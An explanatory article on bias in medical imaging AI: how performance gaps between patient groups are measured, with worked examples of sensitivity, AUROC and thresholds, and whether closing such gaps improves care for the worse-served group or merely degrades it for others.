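# Bias Mitigation in Medical Imaging AI: Levelling Up and Levelling Down Between Patient Groups

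## What it means for a diagnostic model to perform worse for one group

Medical imaging AI is software that reads X-rays, scans, skin photographs or microscope slides, most often to help decide whether a patient has a disease. Hospitals already use some of it, for instance in triage, where its output affects whose images a radiologist reads first. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which AI triage cut the average wait for a chest X-ray report from 11.2 days to 2.7.

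A diagnostic model can be accurate on average and still make more mistakes for women than for men, or for Black patients than for white ones. These are protected groups, which are defined by a trait such as sex, race or age and protected from discrimination by law or ethics. A performance gap is the difference between groups on a stated measure. The group with the better result is the better-served group, and the other is the worse-served group. The choice of measure matters because the same model can serve women worse on one measure and better on another.

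### From image to score to call

An image classifier is essentially a very long formula that uses millions of adjustable numbers to turn an image's pixel values into a score between 0 and 1. Developers set those numbers through training, in which they run the formula on many thousands of images labelled, for example, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly so that scores rise for diseased images and fall for healthy ones.

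Few of the labels come from a radiologist who looked at the image to label it. For example, software labelled ChestX-ray14, a widely used collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, by searching the written radiology reports for keywords. Matsuo and colleagues note that these labels contain errors that can impair a model.

Turning a model's scores into diagnoses requires a decision threshold, and the model flags every image that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. Developers usually choose one threshold for all patients.

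Two rates describe how well a model performs for a group. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, so a sensitivity of 90% means the model misses one ill patient in ten. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags, and those flagged may face a needless scan or biopsy. The invented counts below show how one cancer model performs in two groups at the same threshold.

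| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cancer, flagged | 180 | 75 |
| Cancer, missed | 20 | 25 |
| No cancer, flagged | 80 | 45 |
| No cancer, not flagged | 720 | 855 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |

A developer who pooled the groups would report a sensitivity of 85% (255 of 300 cancers), which does not show the gap between them. The model performs worse for Group B on sensitivity but better on the false positive rate.

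Sensitivity and false positive rate change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. For example, three patients with cancer might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy patients 0.5 and 0.2. The patient with cancer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, point out that two groups with the same AUROC will still differ in sensitivity and false positive rate if one group's scores are higher overall.

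A model is well calibrated when its scores match real probabilities, so that about 30 of every 100 patients who score 0.3 have the disease. Deep learning models, the many-layered networks behind most current systems, tend to be poorly calibrated, according to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024). Calibration matters because a doctor combines the score with symptoms and other tests, and has to know how much weight to give each. Suppose a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 30% risk of cancer in group A and a 50% risk in group B. A doctor who reads the score the same way for everyone will order too few biopsies in group B.

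### What equal treatment could mean

A parity measure is a definition of fairness that requires some rate to be equal across groups. Research on medical images often uses three of them: demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group for a callback, regardless of how many patients in each group are ill. The model in the table fails this test because it flags 26% of group A and 12% of group B, but group A has twice as many cancers. Flagging 26% of group B would mean 260 flags in a group with 100 cancers, so at least 160 healthy people would have needless follow-up. Flagging only 12% of group A would mean 120 flags in a group with 200 cancers, so the model would miss at least 80 of them.

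A model that diagnoses every patient correctly can still violate demographic parity, which requires it to flag the same share of patients in each group. Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante (2022), in *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, imagine two groups of 20 patients, with eight ill in one and four in the other. A model that flags exactly those twelve patients flags 40% of the first group and 20% of the second. Ricci Lara and colleagues think the measure may suit decisions about loans or hiring, but not the diagnosis of a disease that is more common in one group.

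Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity, so that patients with cancer face the same risk of a missed diagnosis in both groups. The perfect model meets this criterion because it catches every cancer. The model in the table fails because it misses 10% of cancers in group A and 25% in group B. Equal opportunity does not cover false alarms.

Equalised odds requires equal sensitivity and an equal false positive rate across groups, so that patients with cancer run the same risk of a missed diagnosis whatever their group, and patients without it the same risk of needless follow-up. Which risk should take priority depends on how the model is used. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, focus on missed disease because they expect hospitals to use such models for screening and triage, where a miss usually harms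 the patient more than a false alarm.

When a disease is more common in one group, only a perfect model can equalise sensitivity, the false positive rate and the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Suppose a developer improves the model in the table until it has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. In group A it flags 180 patients with cancer and 80 without, so 69% of the flagged patients have cancer. In group B it flags 90 with cancer and 90 without, so 50% do. The model satisfies equalised odds, but a flag is weaker evidence of cancer in group B. Ricci Lara and colleagues conclude that no single definition of fairness will fit all of medical imaging.

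### Underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues made the problem prominent with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, published in December 2021. They tested whether chest X-ray models wrongly label patients healthy more often in some groups than in others. Their concern was triage, where a patient given the wrong disease label still sees a clinician, who may correct the mistake, but a patient labelled healthy goes to the back of the queue.

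The researchers trained a 121-layer DenseNet separately on three public collections, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and ChestX-ray14, and then on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). In each setting they trained five copies from different random starting points and averaged the results. The models received only the images, without the patient's sex, age or race, and the researchers applied one threshold to all groups. The average AUROC ranged from 0.805 to 0.859, at or close to the best results of the time.

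The datasets use the label "no finding" for images with none of the listed diseases. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a listed disease to whom the model gave that label. This is the false positive rate of the "no finding" label, so a false positive here means a missed disease.

In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three collections for which race and insurance records were available, the models underdiagnosed five groups more often than others: female patients, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher underdiagnosis rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the rates were highest for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. In CheXpert and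 the combined data, the models also underdiagnosed female and younger patients more often.

In ChestX-ray14, unlike the other two independent sources, the models underdiagnosed men and patients over 80 the most. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect that small numbers explain this, since only 37 test images of patients over 80 carried the "no finding" label. They also point to the images' unusual source, a research hospital that admits only people with an illness under study. Both explanations are plausible, but "AI underdiagnoses women" is still too general a summary of the results.

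Groups with more underdiagnosis also mostly had less overdiagnosis, meaning that the models less often labelled their healthy members as diseased. If the models were just worse at reading these patients' images, both kinds of error should have been more common. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as selective underdiagnosis rather than general noise. Using the same threshold for every group would produce this pattern if the models gave these groups lower disease scores, so the finding leaves open whether the models are any worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones within these groups.

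Software had extracted the labels from clinical records. If doctors had already overlooked disease in Black patients, the labels would contain the same errors, and nobody had checked whether the software itself worked equally well for every group. Which group a model serves worse also depends on the measure. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues computed the chance that a patient whom the model classifies as healthy is in fact ill, and on that measure the models tended to do better for women than for men and for young patients than for old ones, even though they underdiagnosed young patients the most. This is because few patients under 20 are ill, so a "no finding" result is usually right for them even from a model that misses many of the ill ones.

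### Gaps in newer models

Better networks have not eliminated the gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues built 117 chest X-ray classifiers on nine public image encoders, which are networks that condense an image into a list of numbers for a simple classifier to score. They compared race groups within each of two hospitals, using one threshold per model. In one hospital, the false positive rate differed significantly between race groups in 107 of the 117 models, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. In the other, it differed significantly in 54 models, with a median gap of 6. AUROC did not differ significantly between race groups for any model in either hospital.

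A model's gaps between groups can also be compared with those of human readers. Yang and colleagues studied CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with their written reports, without disease labels. On 666 images from CheXpert, it detected disease about as well as board-certified radiologists, but its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. On a Spanish dataset, the model's rate of missed disease differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest difference was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, though that figure is somewhat uncertain because it is based on only 102 cases.

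Performance gaps between groups also occur outside X-ray imaging, but not in every diagnostic task. Caruso (2025), in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, reports on a Harvard Medical School team that ran four models on tissue slides from 20 types of cancer. Accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. In breast screening, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, found no notable differences between an AI system and the first human reader in any group by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. Two small groups fell short of the study's statistical standard for sensitivity, but they contained few cancers. These results are only partly reassuring, because comparing the AI with a human within each group would not reveal a group for which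 both do badly.

### Two ways to close a gap

In the studies that Ricci Lara and colleagues reviewed, attempts to close a performance gap between groups occasionally improved or worsened the model for every group. More often, the worse-served group gained while another group lost. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already noted that equalising both false positive and false negative rates across groups can require deliberately randomising the model's decisions for some patients. They also doubted that it is ethically desirable to worsen a model for one group for the sake of equality.

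Ferrante and Echeveste show that making a model worse can close the gap between groups. If any model that does better in one group than in another has a share of its answers replaced with coin tosses, the gap shrinks as that share grows. When every answer is a coin toss, the model performs equally in both groups but is useless. In the table above, a hospital could equalise sensitivity at 75% by randomly ignoring one in six of the model's flags in group A. The hospital would then miss 30 more cancers in group A, about 13 healthy patients there would avoid needless follow-up, and nobody in group B would be better off.

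A performance gap between two groups can close because the model improves for the worse-served group or because it gets worse for the better-served group. A parity measure shows the same equality in both cases. Making the model worse for the better-served group is sometimes easier, because it requires no new data and no better model.

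## How to tell whether a gap is real and where it arises

A measured performance gap between two groups can have several causes, and a developer needs to find the cause before deciding what to fix. The model may read one group's images less well, or its threshold may suit one group better than the other. The gap may also come from the test itself, for instance if it included too few patients or compared groups from different hospitals. Retraining is the wrong response to several of these problems, and retraining to close a gap that doesn't exist may needlessly make the model worse.

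### Ranking gaps and threshold gaps

In a ranking gap, the model distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones less well in one group, so that group has a lower AUROC. In a threshold gap, the model ranks patients equally well in both groups, but one group's scores are higher, so a shared threshold flags more of that group's patients, both ill and healthy. In the invented example below, every score in group B is 0.2 lower than its counterpart in group A.

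| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of ill patients | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Scores of healthy patients | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Ill patients flagged at 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Healthy patients flagged at 0.55 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

With a threshold of 0.35 for group B, the two groups would have identical error rates.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in the same kind of network that had produced the underdiagnosis results. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC for the "no finding" label was 0.85 for both Black and white patients. But at the shared threshold, the model wrongly gave that label to 25% of Black patients with a listed disease and 19% of white patients with one. It also correctly gave the label to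 80% of healthy Black patients and 75% of healthy white patients. Glocker and colleagues conclude that most such shifts mean a model performs differently for a group rather than worse. That is fair for ranking, but a hospital using the shared threshold would still miss disease more often in its Black patients.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Audits often report the difference between the best and worst group results. This difference cannot be negative, so when the groups are truly equal, chance can only raise it above zero. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of exactly 80% in each of four groups, and the test includes 100 ill patients from each. The measured sensitivities will vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest will average about 8 points. With ten such groups, it will average about 12.

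*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways of summarising differences between groups and found that all of them overstate the true differences. In one simulation of 5,000 people, the overstatement grew as the people were divided into more, smaller groups. An audit that combines race, sex and age will therefore tend to find larger gaps than an audit by sex alone, even if the model performs equally well for every group.

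When an auditor measures the gap between groups as the variance of their results, sampling noise inflates that variance, on average, by the average squared standard error of the group results. The auditor can estimate this amount and subtract it. Getting a margin of error is harder, because the usual method, the bootstrap, draws repeated random samples from the test data, and each draw adds more sampling noise. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with 100 equally well-served groups, 95% bootstrap intervals never included the true variance of zero, even after the subtraction. They nearly always did after a second correction for the added noise. Lum and colleagues also tested an income-prediction model on US census data. A difference in sensitivity between race and age groups that had seemed certain could no longer be distinguished from zero after the corrections. They warn that retraining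 a model to remove such a gap would probably make it less useful for every group.

Many patients in X-ray collections have several images. Ten images of one patient carry less information than single images of ten patients, so a test that treats every image as independent underestimates how large a gap could arise by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling race at random among patients, so that any remaining difference between groups was due to chance. At the usual 5% significance level, a test that treated images as independent still detected a difference in false positive rates in 52% of cases, compared with 5% for a test that resampled whole patients.

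Chance does not explain the original underdiagnosis finding, though. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR that differed by 12.2 percentage points between groups defined by race and sex. By Lotfinia and colleagues' estimate, chance would account for 1.7 points at those group sizes, or perhaps twice that given the repeated images.

### Testing 133 models for both kinds of gap

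Glocker and colleagues studied only a few networks and two labels. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the contrast between ranking and threshold holds in general, using 133 models built on 13 public encoders and 702,206 chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images from ten public datasets. The 117 chest models from the previous section cover 13 findings. The researchers set each model's threshold to catch 80% of the diseased images in a separate validation set.

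To estimate the gap that chance alone would produce, the researchers drew random samples of the test patients 1,000 times, including all the images of each patient drawn. They recorded how far each group's result differed from its value on the full test set, and used these differences to estimate the gap to expect between groups that do not differ. An observed gap counted as significant only if it clearly exceeded this expected gap, after a correction for the number of models tested. The table compares the gaps already mentioned with those expected by chance for the two hospitals that record race.

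| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Median AUROC gap needed for significance, before the correction | 0.082 | 0.065 |
| Models with a significant false positive rate gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median false positive rate gap | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
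| Median false positive rate gap expected by chance | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |

The zeros in the first row make large ranking gaps by race unlikely in these models, but the study could easily have missed moderate ones. In MIMIC-CXR, a typical model would have needed an AUROC gap of more than 0.08 for the test to detect it. The researchers also checked the test's sensitivity by adding noise to the scores of one randomly formed group. The test detected the difference in only a quarter of cases when the noise produced a median AUROC gap of 0.042, and in 64% when the median gap was 0.078.

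A second reason for caution is that no race difference in sensitivity was significant in either hospital, although a shift in scores between groups should affect sensitivity as well as the false positive rate. This may be because X-rays with a given finding are much scarcer than X-rays without it. The order of the groups gives indirect support for a shift. In MIMIC-CXR, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. In CheXpert, this happened in 48 models, compared with 39 expected by chance, which is much weaker evidence.

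By contrast, age groups within hospitals differed significantly in AUROC in 64 of the 117 models and in false positive rate in 116, so there is often a ranking gap by age too. AUROC differed by sex in only one of five chest datasets, which came from a Spanish hospital. Eight models showed this difference, and seven of them detect an enlarged heart, which they did better in women. No AUROC difference in skin or retinal images was significant, but some of the groups were very small.

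The choice of encoder seems to have little effect on the race gap. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the tests on 299 further chest models, some with encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each race group and some with an untrained encoder with random weights. The median race gap in false positive rate within hospitals was 9.6 percentage points for the race-balanced encoders, 9.3 for the random one and 9.2 for the public ones. Developers therefore probably can't remove the gap by choosing a different encoder.

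### Hospital, X-ray view and age

Two groups of patients may differ in more than the trait that defines them. A confounder is a factor, such as age, that differs between the groups and also affects the model's results. If a model does badly on elderly patients and the women in a test set are older than the men, it will seem to do badly on women.

Differences between hospitals can also appear as differences between patient groups. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant race difference in AUROC within either hospital for any of the 117 models, but found one in 40 models when they pooled the two hospitals' patients. All 552 Hispanic test patients came from the Boston hospital, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian test patients came from Stanford. Comparing Hispanic with Asian patients in the pooled data therefore largely means comparing Boston with Stanford, which differ in machines, patients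 and record-keeping.

The direction of the X-ray beam, called the view, can also contribute to a gap. The beam usually passes from back to front in patients who can stand and from front to back in those too ill to leave their beds, so the view is related to how ill a patient is. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, an earlier study by William Lotter reduced an underdiagnosis gap between race groups by choosing a separate threshold for each view. But when Lotfinia and colleagues compared race groups only within the same hospital, view and age band, the false positive rate still differed significantly in 88 of the 117 models.

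Age explains much more of the gap between insurance groups. Patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of Medicare patients' X-rays and 28% of Medicaid patients' X-rays. Within hospitals, the false positive rate differed between insurance groups in 116 models, but in only 18 once the researchers compared patients of similar age. Part of that drop occurred because the groups compared were smaller, which raised the gap expected by chance from 2.0 to 5.4 points. The median gap shrank only from 8.9 to 6.3 points.

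Glocker and colleagues adjusted for confounders by resampling the test set until the race groups had similar ages, similar rates of disease and equal numbers. In the original MIMIC-CXR data, Black patients were on average five years younger than white patients and more often had no finding (38% against 29%). After resampling, the rate of missed disease under the "no finding" label fell from 25% to 21% for Black patients and rose from 19% to 20% for white patients. The gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained. On the resampled CheXpert data, the model detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in white patients, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87. They conclude that the model really is worse at finding effusions in Black patients.

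Confounding of this kind would affect even the best possible model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that a model whose scores are the true probabilities of disease will generally still have different error rates in groups with a different mix of cases. Suppose there are only two kinds of image, clear ones, of which 90% show disease, and doubtful ones, of which 20% do. The model gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and flags the clear ones. If group A has 100 of each kind, the model catches 90 of 110 ill patients, or 82%. If group B has 50 clear images and 150 doubtful ones, it catches 45 of 75, or 60%. The AUROC differs as well, at 0.85 and 0.78, although every score is correct. (The errors that remain are irreducible error, which the next section explains.)

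Pfohl and colleagues recommend that auditors also report results weighted so that the groups have the same mix of a suspected confounder. If the gap disappears, the mix explains it. The method works only for confounders that the auditor has thought of and recorded. Reweighting or resampling the test set can help explain a gap, but it doesn't reduce the harm to patients, such as a Black patient whose pneumonia the model misses.

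A threshold gap may also come from the model. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, generated 2,002 artificial brain scans in which they controlled every difference. They gave one group of scans a harmless deformation near the diseased region. This group included 70% of the diseased scans but only 30% of the healthy ones, and a network trained on all the scans learned to treat the deformation as a sign of disease. The gap between the two groups was 22 percentage points larger in sensitivity and 20 points larger in false positive rate than for a network trained on the same scans without the deformation. Overall accuracy was also higher, at 88% compared with 85%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the biased model.

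It is hard to tell from real images whether a model has learned such a shortcut from race. Networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which researchers have taken as a warning that disease models may rely on race. Glocker and colleagues found that features from a network trained only on everyday photographs predicted race about as well as features from a disease model, so finding this information in a disease model does not prove that the model uses it. They also trained a model on data from each of two hospitals and tested it on the other's. The gaps stayed much the same, which they take as a sign that the gaps come from the test patients. This is suggestive at best, because both hospitals' records could contain the same misleading association.

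### Wrong labels and unrepresentative patients

All of these comparisons use the labels as the ground truth. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes random label noise, where errors occur haphazardly across patients, from systematic label bias, where errors in a group's labels run in one direction.

Random errors in the test labels make a model look less accurate than it is. If a model is right about 95% of patients in each of two groups, but the test labels are wrong for 2% of patients in one group and 10% in the other, its measured accuracy will be about 93% and 86%. Labels in the standard chest X-ray collections are noisiest for the oldest patients, according to research that Petersen and colleagues cite, so some of the age gap in AUROC may come from the labels. A model trained on labels with purely random errors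 can still learn the right rule if it has enough data.

Label bias is more dangerous because a test can miss it completely. Suppose 100 patients in each group have a disease, and doctors recorded it in all 100 in group A but in only 70 in group B. A model that reproduces those records exactly will have a measured sensitivity of 100% in both groups, but its true sensitivity in group B is 70%. A poor choice of what to predict can cause the same problem. Petersen and colleagues give the example of a commercial program that estimated patients' medical needs from their past health-care costs. People with less access to care had lower costs, so the program underestimated how ill they were.

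Selection bias arises when the patients in the data differ from those the model will be used on. Ferrante and Echeveste point out that groups with poor access to health care tend to reach a hospital later, when their disease is more advanced and easier to see. A model may then seem to work as well for these groups as for others, even though it would miss the same disease at an early stage.

Equal test scores are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal performance, as Petersen and colleagues argue. The model with the noisy labels served both groups equally well despite unequal scores, while the model trained on the biased records had equal scores but missed 30% of the ill patients in one group. Similar AUROCs for race groups in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert may likewise not mean equal performance, since the labels come from radiologists' reports. Finding out requires better evidence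 about who was ill, such as biopsies or a fresh reading by several experts, because statistical analysis of the existing records cannot settle the question.

### Measures that are themselves biased

Some measures give one group a lower score even when the model makes equally large errors in every group. Researchers often judge a model that outlines organs by its Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect outline scores 1. If a model draws a square organ one pixel too small on every side, it scores 0.90 when the organ is 20 pixels wide but 0.78 when it is 10 pixels wide. Ferrante and Echeveste warn that an audit could mistake this for bias against children, whose hearts and lungs are smaller. Hospitals with older equipment face the same problem, because an organ covers fewer pixels in a low-resolution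 image. Reducing all images to the same resolution before scoring removes that difference, and a normalised version of the Dice score may help with organ size.

A minority group's scores can also appear less reliable only because the group is small. The expected calibration error, the most common measure of how far scores stray from real probabilities, rises as the number of test patients falls. An auditor can compare equal numbers of patients from each group, but this discards data and may leave little to compare when the minority is very small.

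### What moving the threshold can do

If a gap survives these checks and turns out to be a threshold gap, a hospital can change it without retraining the model by using a different threshold for one of the groups. Lowering a group's threshold reduces missed disease but increases false alarms. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the models of Lotfinia and colleagues typically caught a finding in 50% of X-rays of Hispanic patients who had it, compared with 70% for white patients. They also raised false alarms on 13% of X-rays without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients. A lower threshold for Hispanic patients would raise both of their rates. A hospital might accept the extra false alarms to catch more collapsed lungs, but not to catch more healed fractures.

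Moving the threshold cannot close a ranking gap. It would still trade one kind of error for the other, but the model would remain worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones in the affected group. Only a better model or more informative images could change that. Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers and hospitals to examine the threshold for each group before they retrain anything. They did not test whether separate thresholds would work in practice, and a threshold chosen from a few dozen patients with the disease would depend a good deal on chance.

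## Three sources of error, and why training can remove only two

A model may rank patients less well in one group because it is too simple to fit that group, because it learned from too few of the group's images, or because those images show too little of the disease. Better training can fix the first two problems but not the third, since no model can use information that an image does not contain. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) expressed this distinction as a formula for each group's error, and Petersen and colleagues adapted it to medicine.

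### Splitting a group's error into three parts

The formula uses the squared error, which is the squared difference between a model's score and the outcome. A score of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the patient is ill (outcome 1) and 0.64 if the patient is healthy (outcome 0). In simplified notation, a group's expected squared error is:

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(M − P)²] + E[(S − M)²] + E[(P − Y)²]

- Y is the patient's true outcome, 1 or 0.
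- S is the score that the patient's image gets from a model trained on one particular set of images.
- M is the average score the same image would get from many models, each trained on a different set of images drawn in the same way.
- P is the true share of ill patients among members of the group with that image. The best possible model would give this as its score.
- E is the average over the group's patients and over possible training sets.

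The squared estimator bias, E[(M − P)²], is high when models of this kind consistently overestimate or underestimate the risk for a group's patients. ("Bias" is a statistical term here and does not imply prejudice.) The estimator variance, E[(S − M)²], is high when a group's scores depend heavily on which patients were in the training set. The irreducible error, E[(P − Y)²], also called Bayes error, remains even if every score equals the patient's true risk, because some patients with identical images are ill and others are not.

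Suppose 30% of group B's patients with a certain image are ill. Half of all training sets produce a model that scores the image 0.4, and the other half produce one that scores it 0.6. The average score is 0.5, so the squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04. The variance is 0.1², or 0.01. The irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Perfect training would remove the bias and variance, reducing the total error from 0.26 to 0.21.

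The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts, so the differences can cancel. A group with an easy task and few training images may have the same error as a group with a hard task and many images. Chen and colleagues derive similar formulas for error rates. In these formulas, variance sometimes lowers the error rate, because when the usual answer is wrong, a model that departs from it is right.

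They also prove that if the irreducible error differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors across them unless it gets new information or has added bias or variance. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, similarly separate discrimination inherent in the data from discrimination that arises in model development. They find that leading fairness techniques already remove the second kind effectively on standard tabular datasets, which they consider overused. Any further improvement on those datasets would have to come from better data.

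### When under-representation hurts a group

Standard training minimises the average error over all training images, so large groups count for more. If 95% of the images come from group A and the rest from group B, a change that lowers A's error by 0.1 percentage points improves the average even if it raises B's error by one point. Whether training harms B depends on the model and on how the groups differ.

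A model's decision boundary separates the images it classifies as diseased from those it classifies as healthy. If the same boundary is best for every group, under-representation does no harm, because the model can learn the boundary from group A's images and apply it to group B. In an earlier study of Alzheimer's disease and brain scans, Petersen and colleagues replaced some of the men in the training set with women, and results improved slightly for both sexes. This could happen if the signs of disease are alike in both sexes but clearer in women's scans.

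Groups may also need different boundaries that the model cannot draw, either because it is too rigid or because the images do not reveal a patient's group. According to *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), a model that cannot tell the groups apart must give them all the same weighted compromise. Suppose a shadow means a 20% risk of disease in group A and an 80% risk in group B, and nine in ten patients with the shadow belong to A. The best single score is 0.26, which is nearly right for A and far too low for B. More images in the same proportions would not change that score. Images vary widely in how well they reveal the group. In eleven combinations of dataset and trait, networks trained to recognise the group had AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.99.

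The developer could include each patient's group in the model's input. Pfohl and colleagues show that this should help when the same image implies different risks in different groups, and otherwise has no expected benefit. The risks can differ even if the disease looks the same in every group, provided it is more common in one. The developer could also train a separate model for each group, but each model would then have less data. When Chen and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests that did not use images, errors rose in both groups.

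A flexible network could learn the best boundary for every group, but with few images from group B it may not find that group's boundary. Petersen and colleagues cite chest X-ray models by Larrazabal and colleagues that did worse for whichever sex was in the minority than models trained on that sex alone, although networks can easily recognise sex from a chest X-ray. Recognising the group may even add to the problem. For *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023), researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the ill patients of one sex in MIMIC-CXR as healthy, and the model also got worse for the other sex, whose labels were intact. They suspect the network had learned a separate rule for each sex, which left fewer images for learning each rule.

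Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, cover these possibilities with one approximate formula for a group's error:

error ≈ a/n₁ᵖ + b/nᵠ + d

Here n₁ is the number of training images from the group, n is the total number from all groups, and d is the error that would remain however many images of the same kind were added. The constants a, b, p and q describe how quickly the error falls as images are added. If a is zero, only the total matters, as when one decision boundary suits everyone. If b is zero, other groups' images do not help, as when each group has its own model. For skin photographs, the fitted curves suggested that older patients' images helped the model with patients under 55, but that the younger patients' images did not help it with older patients.

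The formula also implies that collecting extra data from small groups can benefit the average patient. If groups differ only in size, the training set that minimises the average error over-represents the small ones, because a few more images reduce the error more in a small group than in a large one. When p is 1, a group that makes up 10% of patients should supply 25% of the images.

In practice, a group's share of the training data can affect a model's performance on that group considerably or not at all. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) first trained models on a random sample of each dataset, then continued training on eleven sets of equal size, in which one group's share ranged from 0 to 100%. A model that detects fluid around the lungs did equally well on older patients whether the second stage used only their images or none of them. In skin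 photographs collected from several sources, accuracy for one source was almost 10% lower when the second stage included none of its images.

Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit: the group was rare in the original data, the model performed poorly on it, or it had an uneven mix of ill and healthy patients. Alloula and colleagues propose instead that a group's share of the data matters when the network's representation already separates that group's images from those of other groups. This fits Petersen and colleagues' view that the effect depends on how different the groups are. The evidence that separation causes the effect is still preliminary. The first stage of training also included patients from every group, so the experiment did not test what happens to a group that is missing from the start.

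### A group with a harder task

Irreducible error is easiest to see when the model is already as good as it can be. Suppose a model uses one feature of an image, such as the brightness of one region. The feature averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in ill ones, and half the patients are ill. Values follow a bell curve around these averages, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B, perhaps because other tissue obscures the region more often in group B.

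The best threshold is 1 for both groups, halfway between the healthy and ill averages. In group A, this is one standard deviation from each average, so 15.9% of healthy patients fall above it and 15.9% of ill patients fall below it. In group B, it is only two-thirds of a standard deviation from each average, so the error rate is 25.2%. Under-representation does not cause group B's higher error rate, because even a million more images from that group would leave the best threshold at 1.

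If the model uses only this feature, equalizing error rates therefore requires making it worse for group A. A developer could raise A's threshold to about 1.95, which would make the model miss 48% of A's ill patients instead of 16%. Replacing 27% of A's results with coin tosses would raise the error rate by the same amount, and neither change would help anyone in group B.

Equalising only sensitivity also raises the error rate in one group. With a threshold of 0.5 for group B, the model would catch 84% of ill patients in both groups, but B's false positive rate would rise from 25% to 37% and its overall error rate to 26.4%. Raising A's threshold to 1.33 would instead lower A's sensitivity to B's 75% and raise A's error rate to 17.2%. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this result, using a standard approximation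 to error rates. If ill and healthy patients are harder to tell apart in one group, equal sensitivity means that at least one group gets a less accurate classifier than it could have had. The proof treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but a hospital may consider one worse than the other.

If a second measurement is as good as the first and its noise is independent, averaging the two reduces B's standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.06 and its best possible error rate to 17.3%. The table shows the best possible error rate with one, two and three such measurements.

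| Measurements per patient | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Two | 7.9% | 17.3% |
| Three | 4.2% | 12.4% |

Giving only group B a second measurement nearly closes the gap. Giving everyone a second measurement leaves both groups much better off, but the gap stays at about 9 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at the gap would see no progress.

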